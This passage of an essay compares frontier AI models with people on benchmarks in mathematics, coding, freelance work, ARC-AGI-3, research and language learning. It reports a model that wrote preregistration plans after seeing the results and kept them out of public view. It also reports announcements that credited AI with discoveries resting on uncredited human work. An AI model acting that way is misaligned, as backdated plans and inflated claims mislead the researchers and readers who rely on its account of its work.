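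Checking the results takes far longer than publishing them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard went through 30 manuscripts connected with his field and found only seven relevant, and just one had a formal proof in Lean. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the manuscripts he looked at, which he thought cited other people's work better than before.

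The model seems much better at finding proofs than at explaining them. Explanation is a large part of a mathematician's work, because other people need to understand a proof before they can use its ideas elsewhere. Still, Epoch AI's *AI in math* (2026) found that mathematicians acknowledged using AI in 25% of new mathematics preprints (papers posted before journal review) in August 2026, up from 4% in April. In 6% of the preprints, they credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. This is some of the best evidence that the models are useful, because it comes from people who have reputations to protect and no need to sell a model.

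### Software

Independent coding tests often compare models with one another rather than with people. Epoch AI, for example, ranks GPT-6 Astra first in mathematics but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. METR's time horizons, described in the previous section, relate models' performance to how long tasks take people, but the tasks are fairly self-contained.

In one large project, AI ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, in 11 days with one engineer supervising. The port came to 535,496 lines of code, or about 48,700 a day. To read every line as it arrived, the engineer would have had to read more than one a second for ten hours a day.

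No person writes code that fast, but the number of lines is a poor measure of programming ability, since a bad programmer can also write a lot of them. The speed is useful only if the code works, and one person could not have reviewed every line in that time, so confidence in the port has to come mainly from automatic tests and comparisons with the original program's behaviour. The original program also showed the agents what the new one should do, which spared them much of the design work, so the case is evidence that they can rewrite software very quickly, but not that they can decide what software to build.

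### Professional documents

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested models from OpenAI and other companies on tasks from 44 occupations, including compliance officer, film editor and real estate broker. The occupations come from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Graders compared a model's finished product with a professional's and chose the one they preferred.

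The benchmark's tasks are samples of real work, so it avoids the main problem with using a bar exam to judge a lawyer. In 2025 Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the best models were approaching the quality of experts' work. In later results on the benchmark, the best model won or tied about 74% of its comparisons with experts.

The 74% includes ties as well as comparisons in which graders preferred the model's work. They preferred the professional's work in the remaining 26%, so the model won more often than it lost if fewer than 48% of the comparisons were ties. If ties were more common than that, "as good as the experts" would be a fairer summary than "better".

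The result also comes from OpenAI, which designed the benchmark and sells some of the models it tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs its own version, but it ranks models against each other. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on a rating scale like the one used in chess. By the usual formula, the newer model would win about 44% of comparisons between the two:

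1 / (1 + 10^(45/400)) ≈ 0.44.

GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for the older model, so it may have done less work before stopping. A model that sets records in mathematics can therefore be worse than an older one for someone who needs a report.

Preferring one document to another is also a fairly lenient standard, because an employer could reasonably prefer a model's document to a professional's and still need someone to find the mistake in it. On a separate Artificial Analysis test of reasoning about professional documents, GPT-6 Astra met every requirement of a task on 31% of attempts.

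Security is another field where the work is not conversation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses a simulated network to measure how far models can get through an intrusion on their own.

### One system, several kinds of work

A specialised system could do well in one of these fields and be useless in the rest. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, therefore gave one model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a series of very different jobs. He described them in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, 9 November 2026).

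He asked the model to turn a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this. The model analysed the code of the keyboard's two control apps, worked out how to change the key colours and detect joystick movements, and wrote six playable games on its first attempt.

Mollick also asked the model to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. After screening 22 ideas, it chose a service that alerts equipment salespeople to park and water projects before they go out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed by the plan if a team of his MBA students had produced it. He stopped before the business could start trading, so nobody knows whether it would have made money. The model's estimate of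 the chance of success was 20–40%.

Another job was to recreate a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading. The model built a website that covered all 35 major works on Auden's list and added notes from his published criticism. Mollick checked the site himself and with other AIs and found no major errors. The first version, though accurate, was joyless, and the second was a children's game in which the user rang bells. The model also wrote confident readings of the poems that did not take into account what Auden had said about them. It could fix each problem within minutes, but Mollick had to point each one out first.

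Finally, it found a research question in entrepreneurship and wrote a paper about it. Using public data, it estimated that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. On a first reading, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it was 182 pages long, because the model responded to every criticism by adding a new analysis and never cut anything. He had also asked it to preregister the study, which means publicly committing to a hypothesis and method beforehand. The model wrote plans but kept them inside the project, and it wrote some after seeing earlier results.

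This last fault is more than a matter of taste, because researchers preregister to keep themselves from adjusting their predictions to fit what they find, and a plan written after the results cannot prevent that.

Mollick concludes that the model is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. But he compares its work with that of a team of MBA students and a second-year doctoral student, who are capable but still learning to do what experts do. He also chose the tasks and was the only judge, and he knew he was judging an AI. In response, the education writer Stephen Downes found the demonstration convincing but could not afford to repeat it (Downes, 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). The tests are good evidence that one model can do useful work in very different fields, but much weaker evidence that its work equals an expert's in each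 of them.

### Whose discovery is it?

Mollick described the feedback he gave to improve the literature course, so his contribution is clear. Human and AI contributions to a scientific discovery can be harder to separate. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A group in Copenhagen objected, saying they had studied the system for four years and had shared their findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

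If the group is right, it deserves much of the credit, but what Claude can do would still be unclear. The shared findings might have contained the main idea, so that Claude only had to restate it, or they might have been puzzling observations that Claude was the first to explain. To find out, researchers could give the same model the background literature without the group's findings, or give the findings to other biologists and see how many reach the same conclusion.

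Scientists also build on each other's work, and their discoveries are still their own, but we expect them to say whose results they used. This matters even more for claims about AI, because failing to credit a human idea makes the model look more capable than it is.

Mathematics has had similar disputes. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found other people's solutions in existing papers that Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, did not know about. This was still a useful literature search.

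In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were also working on it, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Even a correct proof would not settle whose ideas it used.

The Erdős benchmark gives better evidence of what a model can do by itself. Its makers published the problems and the software, cut off the model's internet access and limited its library to papers from 2022 or earlier. OpenAI published summaries of its model's reasoning for the 722 manuscripts, but not the prompts. In both cases, a proof that passes the Lean check is evidence that the mathematics is right, but outsiders can see how much help the model received only for the benchmark.

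### How much of this is chat

The table lists the main comparisons. The figures for math problems with known answers and for professional documents come from OpenAI, which sells some of the models it tested.

| Field | Human comparison | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A person in the same five-minute test | GPT-4.5 passed for the human 73% of the time (2025) | Jones and Bergen |
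| Persuasion | 56 elite debaters | AI ahead by 4.6 points (June 2026) | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Forecasting tournament | Hundreds of entrants | AIs first, second and fifth (September 2026) | Metaculus |
| Forecasting benchmark | Superforecasters | Probable parity (July 2026) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Mathematics with known answers | None; specialists wrote the problems | 98% (September 2026) | OpenAI |
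| Open Erdős problems | No known human solutions | 2 of 68 solved (2026) | Adamczewski and Bloom |
| Other open problems | No known human solutions, by OpenAI's account | 722 manuscripts; Lean proofs for about 42% of main results (late 2026) | OpenAI; outside checking continues |
| Rewriting software | No matched human team | 535,496 lines in 11 days | No controlled test |
| Professional documents | Experts with 14 years' experience on average | About 74% wins or ties | OpenAI |
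| Mixed projects | MBA and doctoral students | Comparable or better, with lapses of judgement (November 2026) | Mollick |

"Chatbot" is a good description of the systems in the first two rows, because their task is conversation. In the other eight, the system produces a probability, a proof, a program or a document, and conversation is at most the way somebody asks for it. The word is still sometimes used for these systems too. *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, a Scientific American article on complaints about how OpenAI had presented ten new results on open mathematical problems, called the model that produced them the company's "newest chatbot".

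## Tasks on which people still do better

A list of tasks on which people beat LLMs can go out of date within months. In July 2026 people were still better at unfamiliar games, but by September the best system had caught up with them on the leading test of this skill. Each weakness below therefore needs checking against the newest models.

### Games without instructions

That test is ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In its turn-based games, played on a two-dimensional grid, the player is not told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by trying the controls and watching what changes, then plan how to win. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and people can solve all of them.

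The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the AI took with the median among people who completed that level. The claim that people solve every game is about the testers as a group, not each person, as it was for ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of the human games that the average tester would score 48%.

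In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. On 3 September, ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It shows the model the game and carries forward any notes the model writes, but it discards the model's private reasoning before each move. When OpenAI examined it in July, the harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text passed 175,000 characters. The second harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own products. It keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises a long record instead of cutting off the beginning.

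OpenAI had already measured how much this matters. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with the two features switched on, although the model was the same. ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra show an even larger effect:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
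| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning switched off than in the standard harness at maximum effort. Oddly, in the standard harness, the model did better with no private reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately puts more of its thinking into its notes, which the standard harness keeps.

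### Comparing a person with a model or with a system

ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because models from different companies can be compared fairly only under the same conditions, and because the foundation thinks a future general intelligence should manage with only its own notes.

The Provider Adapter seems the fairer harness for comparing models with people. A person playing one of these games remembers what she was thinking a moment ago. If she forgot it after every move and had to rely on notes, she would probably do much worse, but nobody would conclude that she was bad at working out rules. A "species-fair" comparison, in Firestone's sense, removes obstacles of this kind. The Provider Adapter removes this one without supplying any knowledge of the games.

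ARC Prize also describes a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, the model wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. The human testers could not run code, so this result compares a person with a model and its tools. An employer might want that comparison, but it is weaker evidence of who is better at working out an unfamiliar game.

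The harness also affects how fast progress looks. Many reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the older model had played in the standard harness. In that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large gain.

With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. I think this gap has closed, with two reservations. People are still much cheaper. The best run cost $18,817, enough to pay for about 1,000 completed games at the rates ARC Prize paid its testers. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize warns that they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

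### Whole freelance projects

Freelance projects are closer to the real world, since somebody paid for the results. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 240 such projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built it with the data company Scale AI. The projects include animations, architectural plans, product designs, sound editing and data analysis. They took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, and the median price was $200.

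An AI agent receives the written brief and input files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which a majority of evaluators find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. Some agents submitted corrupted files, and some videos ran for 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. In July 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a best score of 15.8%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking of 10 November 2026 with 41.3%, or about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 was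 second with 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra, despite its success at games and mathematics, was third with 20.8%.

Part of the rise may come from changes in the test setup rather than better models. At the launch, the testers allowed each agent $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July they allowed Claude Fable 5 $150, gave the agents more than 30 professional programs and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work.

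The Center for AI Safety says that the best score doubles every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The figures so far fit that rate. At that rate, though, the score would pass 100% in about March 2027, which is impossible, so growth has to slow before then. Nobody can tell from the trend whether that will happen at 60% or 95%. The hardest projects, such as a 3D model of a house that has to be right from every side, still have many files that must agree with one another.

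Freelancers automatically score 100% because the researchers included only projects that a professional had already completed successfully. Another freelancer given the same brief might misread it or produce worse work. The index therefore measures how often AI matches successful work, and the gap between 41% and 100% probably overstates how far AI trails a typical freelancer.

### Why good documents don't add up to finished projects

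The best result on GDPval, the benchmark of professional documents, was about 74% wins or ties, far above the best score on the Remote Labor Index. One reason is that the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as testing tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web search, while the projects in their Remote Labor Index depend much more on audio, video, animation and 3D design.

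Another likely reason is that a project can fail because of one bad part. Suppose a project has ten parts, and an agent does each one acceptably with a probability of 0.915, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing the whole project is

0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.41.

With a probability of 0.84 per part, the chance of finishing the whole project is about 0.17. An improvement of 7.5 percentage points on each part would therefore more than double the number of finished projects. The increase from Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 17.9%, to Claude Fable 5.2 was roughly this large.

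The same arithmetic could explain why researchers disagree about whether progress is gradual, since steady improvement on the parts of larger tasks can produce a sudden rise in the number of those tasks done acceptably. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers to measure LLM performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found broad, continuous improvement and little evidence of sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks.

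The Center for AI Safety found in July that agents' success rate on freelance projects did not fall as the human working time rose. Models could finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, tasks a skilled person does fairly quickly. Failure must therefore depend more on the type of work than on the number of hours, so a time horizon, which METR found useful for software tasks, describes freelance work badly.

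### Tasks and jobs

Even a score of 100% on the Remote Labor Index would not mean AI could do a freelancer's job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. The index leaves out teamwork, work that requires talking to the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

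It also leaves out much of the work of finding out what to do. The professional who had completed each project supplied the brief, and the researchers made sure that it contained enough information. In one project, a client wants a new 3D model of her engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one. A jeweller would normally have to learn this by talking to her. He might also have to explain that the new stone needs a different setting, and start again if she changes her mind after seeing the picture. His job includes helping her decide what to make, as well as making the model. People in most jobs get better at this with experience, and the next section covers that kind of learning.

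Unreliable work is also worth less to a client. If an attempt at a $200 project succeeds 41% of the time, it is worth at most about $83 to her, and less after she spends time checking it. The evaluators needed only 11 minutes per project on average, but they had a professional's version for comparison. A client who cannot tell a sound floor plan from a faulty one would have to pay someone to check it.

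Jobs may therefore change before they disappear. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, reported that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. This fits the idea that people are doing different work, but figures for AI-related projects cannot show whether freelancers as a whole have more or less work.

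### Research without a known answer

Research usually starts without a good brief. To test whether agents can cope with this, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet been published. An agent received a paper's central question, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The paper's authors then graded what the agent produced.

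The agents wrote all the code and ran all the experiments without human help, but they made no substantial progress on either question, and the original authors rejected both results. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have memorised the answers.

Two papers are a very small sample. Researchers may also prefer the approach they took in their own paper, and no other human team tried to answer the same question in six days. The study is good evidence that the agents of July 2026 could not be trusted with an open research question, but weak evidence of how far they were behind people working under the same conditions.

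In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that, by OpenAI's own measurements, over half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range needed human intervention. If that figure and the 35% success rate above cover the same tasks, the agents completed fewer than 18% of them without human intervention.

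How much this matters depends on what the people did. Approving a request for more computing time is a minor intervention, while noticing that an experiment cannot answer the question might be the most valuable part of the work. The figure shows that the system is far from replacing an intern's supervisor, but it does not show that the system is worse than an intern, because human interns also need correcting.

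Newer models have not clearly closed this gap. Models designed evaluations for METR's November update, but METR's staff still did not find the evaluations useful.

### Using a computer and checking work by eye

Most office work requires using software designed for people. The OSWorld benchmarks test this by giving an AI agent tasks on a real computer. The website AI Productivity reports that GPT-5.4 scored 75% on an older version, OSWorld-Verified, slightly above a human baseline of 72.4%. On the newer OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

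The scores of 72.6% and 72.4% don't establish that the model has reached human level, because the human score comes from the older test and its tasks. According to OpenAI's figures, its best model still fails more than a quarter of the new tasks, though it has become faster and more accurate. This is no longer very strong evidence that people are better at using computers in general.

People's advantage is clearer when the work has to look right. One project in the Remote Labor Index requires a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. Claude Fable 5's engagement ring looked good at first glance, but the prongs holding the stone were unprofessional. In July, the Center for AI Safety judged that none of the three sample projects it displayed from Claude Fable 5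 would be acceptable as finished work.

Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check their own work and fix mistakes, especially when checking requires looking, listening or interacting. The evidence supports the conclusion that agents are worse than professionals at checking visual work, but it does not show that poor vision is the reason. To notice a misplaced wall, an agent has to open the file, rotate the model, see the wall and remember where the plan put it, and it will miss the error if any of these steps fails. Agents' persistent trouble with 3D houses in November suggests that they are still behind professionals at this kind of checking.

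People see each ARC-AGI-3 game as a picture, but GPT-6 Astra receives a text description of every frame. Because it can win without processing any images, its success at ARC-AGI-3 is not evidence that it matches people on visual tasks.

### Physical work

Neither a person nor an LLM can fix a leaking pipe through a chat window, but a harness can connect an LLM to a robot. In November 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5.2 was substantially better than its earlier models at controlling physical robots, even on tasks it had not been specifically trained for. Its announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes robots solving a puzzle cube, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing a picture. On RoboDojo, where an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot using camera images, the model beat the other leading models and most systems built specifically for robots.

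This is remarkable for a model whose training began with predicting text, but it is not a comparison with people. A small child can unscrew a bottle cap, and a video of successful attempts does not show how often the robot dropped the bottle. RoboDojo compares AI systems with one another in a simulation, which includes physical properties such as slipperiness only if programmers add them. Anthropic's results give little reason to think that the model could do a plumber's work, which involves reaching behind an unfamiliar boiler, feeling whether a joint is tight and not breaking anything.

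People easily underestimate the difficulty of physical work. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, observe that we do not call somebody intelligent for learning to walk or ride a bicycle, because we expect almost everyone to manage it. They name two main limits of chatbots, the lack of a body and an apparent lack of awareness. Connecting a model to a robot may reduce the first limit. For now, physical work seems to be the widest measurable gap between people and models. This is what we would expect from Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines.

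### Taste and judgement

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni argues in Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* that intelligence tests miss a whole kind of intelligence, and that AI lacks it. He calls the kind they measure objective intelligence, which is the ability to solve problems with clear boundaries and checkable answers, such as finding the cube root of 38,126. Subjective intelligence is the ability to handle vague problems, such as how to live a good life, where it is unclear whether anyone has found the solution. Because a test needs an answer key, it can't measure subjective intelligence, so he thinks that even much higher scores would be no evidence that AI has it.

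His main evidence is the models' writing, which he finds grammatically faultless but lifeless, and he names three very different writers who recently reached the same verdict. He sometimes asks the leading models to write in his style, and the results have never worried him. He expects more training to make no difference, because developers can't measure the quality of prose and so can't improve it. He also thinks that a good description of being rejected in love draws on having felt something like it, which a model has not.

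People can measure a quality without being able to define it. For example, they can choose the livelier of two paragraphs even if they can't say what makes prose lively, and reinforcement learning from human feedback uses choices of this sort. The Remote Labor Index dropped detailed checklists for evaluating design because a product could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. It told evaluators to judge the work as a whole instead.

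How well such judgements agree is less certain than it looks. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an agent's work was acceptable. But when nearly everything fails, agreement is easy. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time:

0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.951.

Comparisons between the products of two agents, in which evaluators could choose either one or call it a tie, give a better figure. Evaluators agreed with each other 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and chose opposite products only 5.9% of the time. Taste therefore seems to be partly shared, so developers can train models on it, though not very precisely. Training on average preferences may produce the smooth, forgettable prose that Mastroianni dislikes.

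Mastroianni also claims that the two kinds of intelligence are unrelated. This is too strong a claim about people, since Pothos and Widdows cite research in which intelligence tests predict job performance, and most jobs involve plenty of vague problems. They also partly support his complaint, since testing has traditionally favoured written answers to prearranged questions, and psychologists such as Robert Sternberg and Howard Gardner have long proposed several intelligences, including practical, creative and interpersonal ones. Mastroianni could reply that abilities linked in people need not be linked in LLMs. This is a good reply, because LLMs often do well at one task and badly at a similar one.

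The Center for AI Safety tested an AI's judgement more directly by building an agent that inspects a freelance project and decides whether a client would accept it. The Center set the agent's strictness to match human verdicts on older models, then had it assess newer ones. Human evaluators accepted 6.25% of GPT-5.5's projects, or 15 of them, while the agent accepted 17.9%, or about 43, so at least 28 of the projects it accepted were ones that people had rejected. The agent could not reliably tell whether a project was good enough, though it ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators did.

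Claude Fable 5.2 improved Mollick's joyless literature website only after he pointed out the problem, which suggests that this weakness remained in November. It is a weakness of judgement, much less serious than lacking a kind of intelligence that no training could supply.

Mastroianni's experiment could be fairer, because he knows which posts are his and has good reason to prefer them. Each year, his regular readers could compare his new posts with a model's imitations, without knowing which were which, to test whether the gap he describes has stayed the same since 2022.

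## How language models learn and how people learn

A person who does a job for a year usually gets better at it, while an LLM doing the same job keeps the same weights unless its developer retrains it. People and LLMs also differ in what they start with, how much information they take in, what feedback they get and how much they choose their own experience.

### What each learner starts with

Developers design the layers of an LLM but set its weights more or less at random before pretraining, so its first predictions are gibberish. Evolution has shaped a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, though linguists disagree about how much of language is innate.

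*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) sets out Chomsky's poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which concludes that children are born with limits on which grammars they will consider. The speech a child hears fits infinitely many grammars, yet children consistently arrive at the right one. For example, to turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front. The simpler rule of moving the first "is" works for short sentences like "The dog is hungry", and most of the questions children hear fit both rules.

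LLMs have no such limits built in. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that developers are "building ghosts" and not animals, because they train models to imitate what people have put on the internet instead of evolving them.

### A million years of listening

Children hear roughly 10 million words a year. *Growing Up in a Digital World*, a study of two-year-olds, used recorders and software to count the words adults spoke around 84 children. The average was 17,267 words a day, or about 6.3 million a year, with yearly totals ranging from 1.5 million to 12.6 million. Bazin and colleagues estimate a total of about 50 million words by the age of five, or 10 million a year. The round figure of 10 million is therefore somewhat high, but of the right order of magnitude.

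Developers of several openly released LLMs have reported training them on more than 10 trillion tokens. A token is about three-quarters of an English word on average, so 10 trillion tokens come to about 7.5 trillion words. At 10 million words a year, a child would need

7.5 × 10¹² / 10⁷ = 750,000 years

to hear that many. At 6.3 million words a year it would take about 1.2 million years. An LLM has therefore had about 150,000 times as many words as a five-year-old. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated the gap at four or five orders of magnitude, or 10,000 to 100,000 times.

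The comparison is unfair to LLMs in one way, because some of their extra text teaches them things a five-year-old hasn't learned, such as organic chemistry, contract law and a dozen programming languages. To find out how much text an LLM needs to learn what a child learns, researchers have to train it on about as much language as a child encounters, as in the BabyLM challenge described below.

### What the word count leaves out

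Frank lists three possible explanations for the gap: children already have some concepts when they start learning words, they can connect words to what they see and touch, and they learn by interacting with other people.

Some defenders of LLMs use the second explanation to argue that children don't really learn from less data. Suppose that a child's eyes send the brain 2 million bytes a second for 12 hours a day. By the age of five, this comes to

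2 × 10⁶ × 12 × 3,600 × 365 × 5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

Ten trillion tokens at about four bytes each is about 4 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child has taken in about four times as much data as the LLM.

However, the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much can be learned from data. An hour of looking at the same kitchen produces billions of bytes but very little new information, while a few thousand bytes of text can explain how a fridge works. Children born blind also learn to talk, so visual data can't be the main reason children need so few words to learn language. Visual data may matter much more for learning how objects behave.

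Another common reply is that evolution did part of the child's learning in advance, so we should compare pretraining with evolution and childhood together. This is partly right, but evolution cannot have passed on a library's worth of information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, which is about one fifty-thousandth of the LLM's training text. Evolution could have passed on a brain that learns well from little data, which would explain the child's advantage without removing it.

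### Feedback and choice

In pretraining, an LLM gets an exact correction for each of trillions of tokens. Children get far less precise feedback, but it depends on what they have just done. A toddler who says "cup" may get the cup, and one who says something unintelligible gets a puzzled look. The two-year-olds in *Growing Up in a Digital World* took part in an average of 829 exchanges a day with adults, or about 300,000 a year.

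Children also choose much of their experience. A toddler who wonders whether a spoon floats can drop it in the bath. Amii's *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies* compares pretraining to sitting a baby in front of a browser that shows random web pages all day, in no order of difficulty.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote the essay on jagged intelligence in The Yale Review, thinks this difference is fundamental. People are curious, constantly intervene in the world, have bodies and care about the consequences of what they do. She cites a 2022 essay in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, however long it was trained.

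Mitchell's description fits pretraining much better than it fits reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and the result depends on what it did, so it can discover methods that no text described. It still doesn't choose its problems, and it can't leave one to look into something odd. LeCun and Browning's claim may also be true but not apply to today's leading systems, because developers train many of them on images and automatic feedback as well as text.

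Mitchell may be right that active, embodied learning explains why people learn as they do, but that would not mean a system needs it to acquire a given ability. GPT-6 Astra has proved new theorems without hands or curiosity, which few people would have expected.

### BabyLM: training on a child's share of words

Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The main test of grammar, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "has" versus "have". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

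Bazin and colleagues report that the best model they reviewed scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. An individual person scores close to 90%. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries in the 2025 challenge were comparable on this test to a Llama model with 70 billion weights. An LLM therefore can't need most of its trillions of training words to learn basic grammar.

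The small models do much worse on the constructions that interested Chomsky. One trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of them. Models of this kind scored barely above chance on forming questions, and increasing their training data to 50 million words did not help. Children handle these sentences like adults by about age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

Some researchers have claimed that LLMs refute Chomsky by learning grammar without any inborn help. Bazin and colleagues say BabyLM does not support this, because models still need far more text than a child hears to score well on every test. They add that BabyLM doesn't prove Chomsky right either, since a better design might later succeed. Wilcox (2025) is more positive about the first BabyLM challenge. He thinks it shows that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text,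 though not yet by humanlike means.

Even models limited to a human-sized amount of text get more exposure to it than a child would. The rules now allow ten passes over the text, so a model in the larger category can see a billion words, equivalent to a century of listening, while a child hears each sentence once. The kind of text also matters surprisingly little. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text, which Bazin and colleagues take as a sign that LLMs and children learn by different computations. Ordering the text from simple to complex has not consistently helped.

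The challenge has also tested whether interaction and pictures help models learn. In the winning interactive entry of 2025, a small model wrote the endings of stories and a larger one scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. But *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no interactive entry did better than the models that learned from text alone, and no entry trained with pictures beat the organisers' baseline. This is weak evidence against Frank's and Mitchell's explanations, because captioned photographs and scores from another model are poor substitutes for a body and a parent, and only one team entered a model trained with pictures that year.

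The 2026 challenge added a category for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) describe the system that was in first place when they submitted it, 11 points above its baseline. They had an LLM summarise the challenge's English text and translate it into the other two languages. This technique is useful for developers, but it makes the comparison with children worse, because a model that learns from an LLM's text benefits indirectly from the trillions of words that LLM was trained on.

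Children can learn a new task from a few examples, but Charpentier and colleagues could not get BabyLM models to do this reliably from examples in the prompt. They cite earlier work which found that the structures this ability depends on develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The table converts these amounts into years.

| Learner | Words | Years of listening at 10 million words a year |
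|---|---|---|
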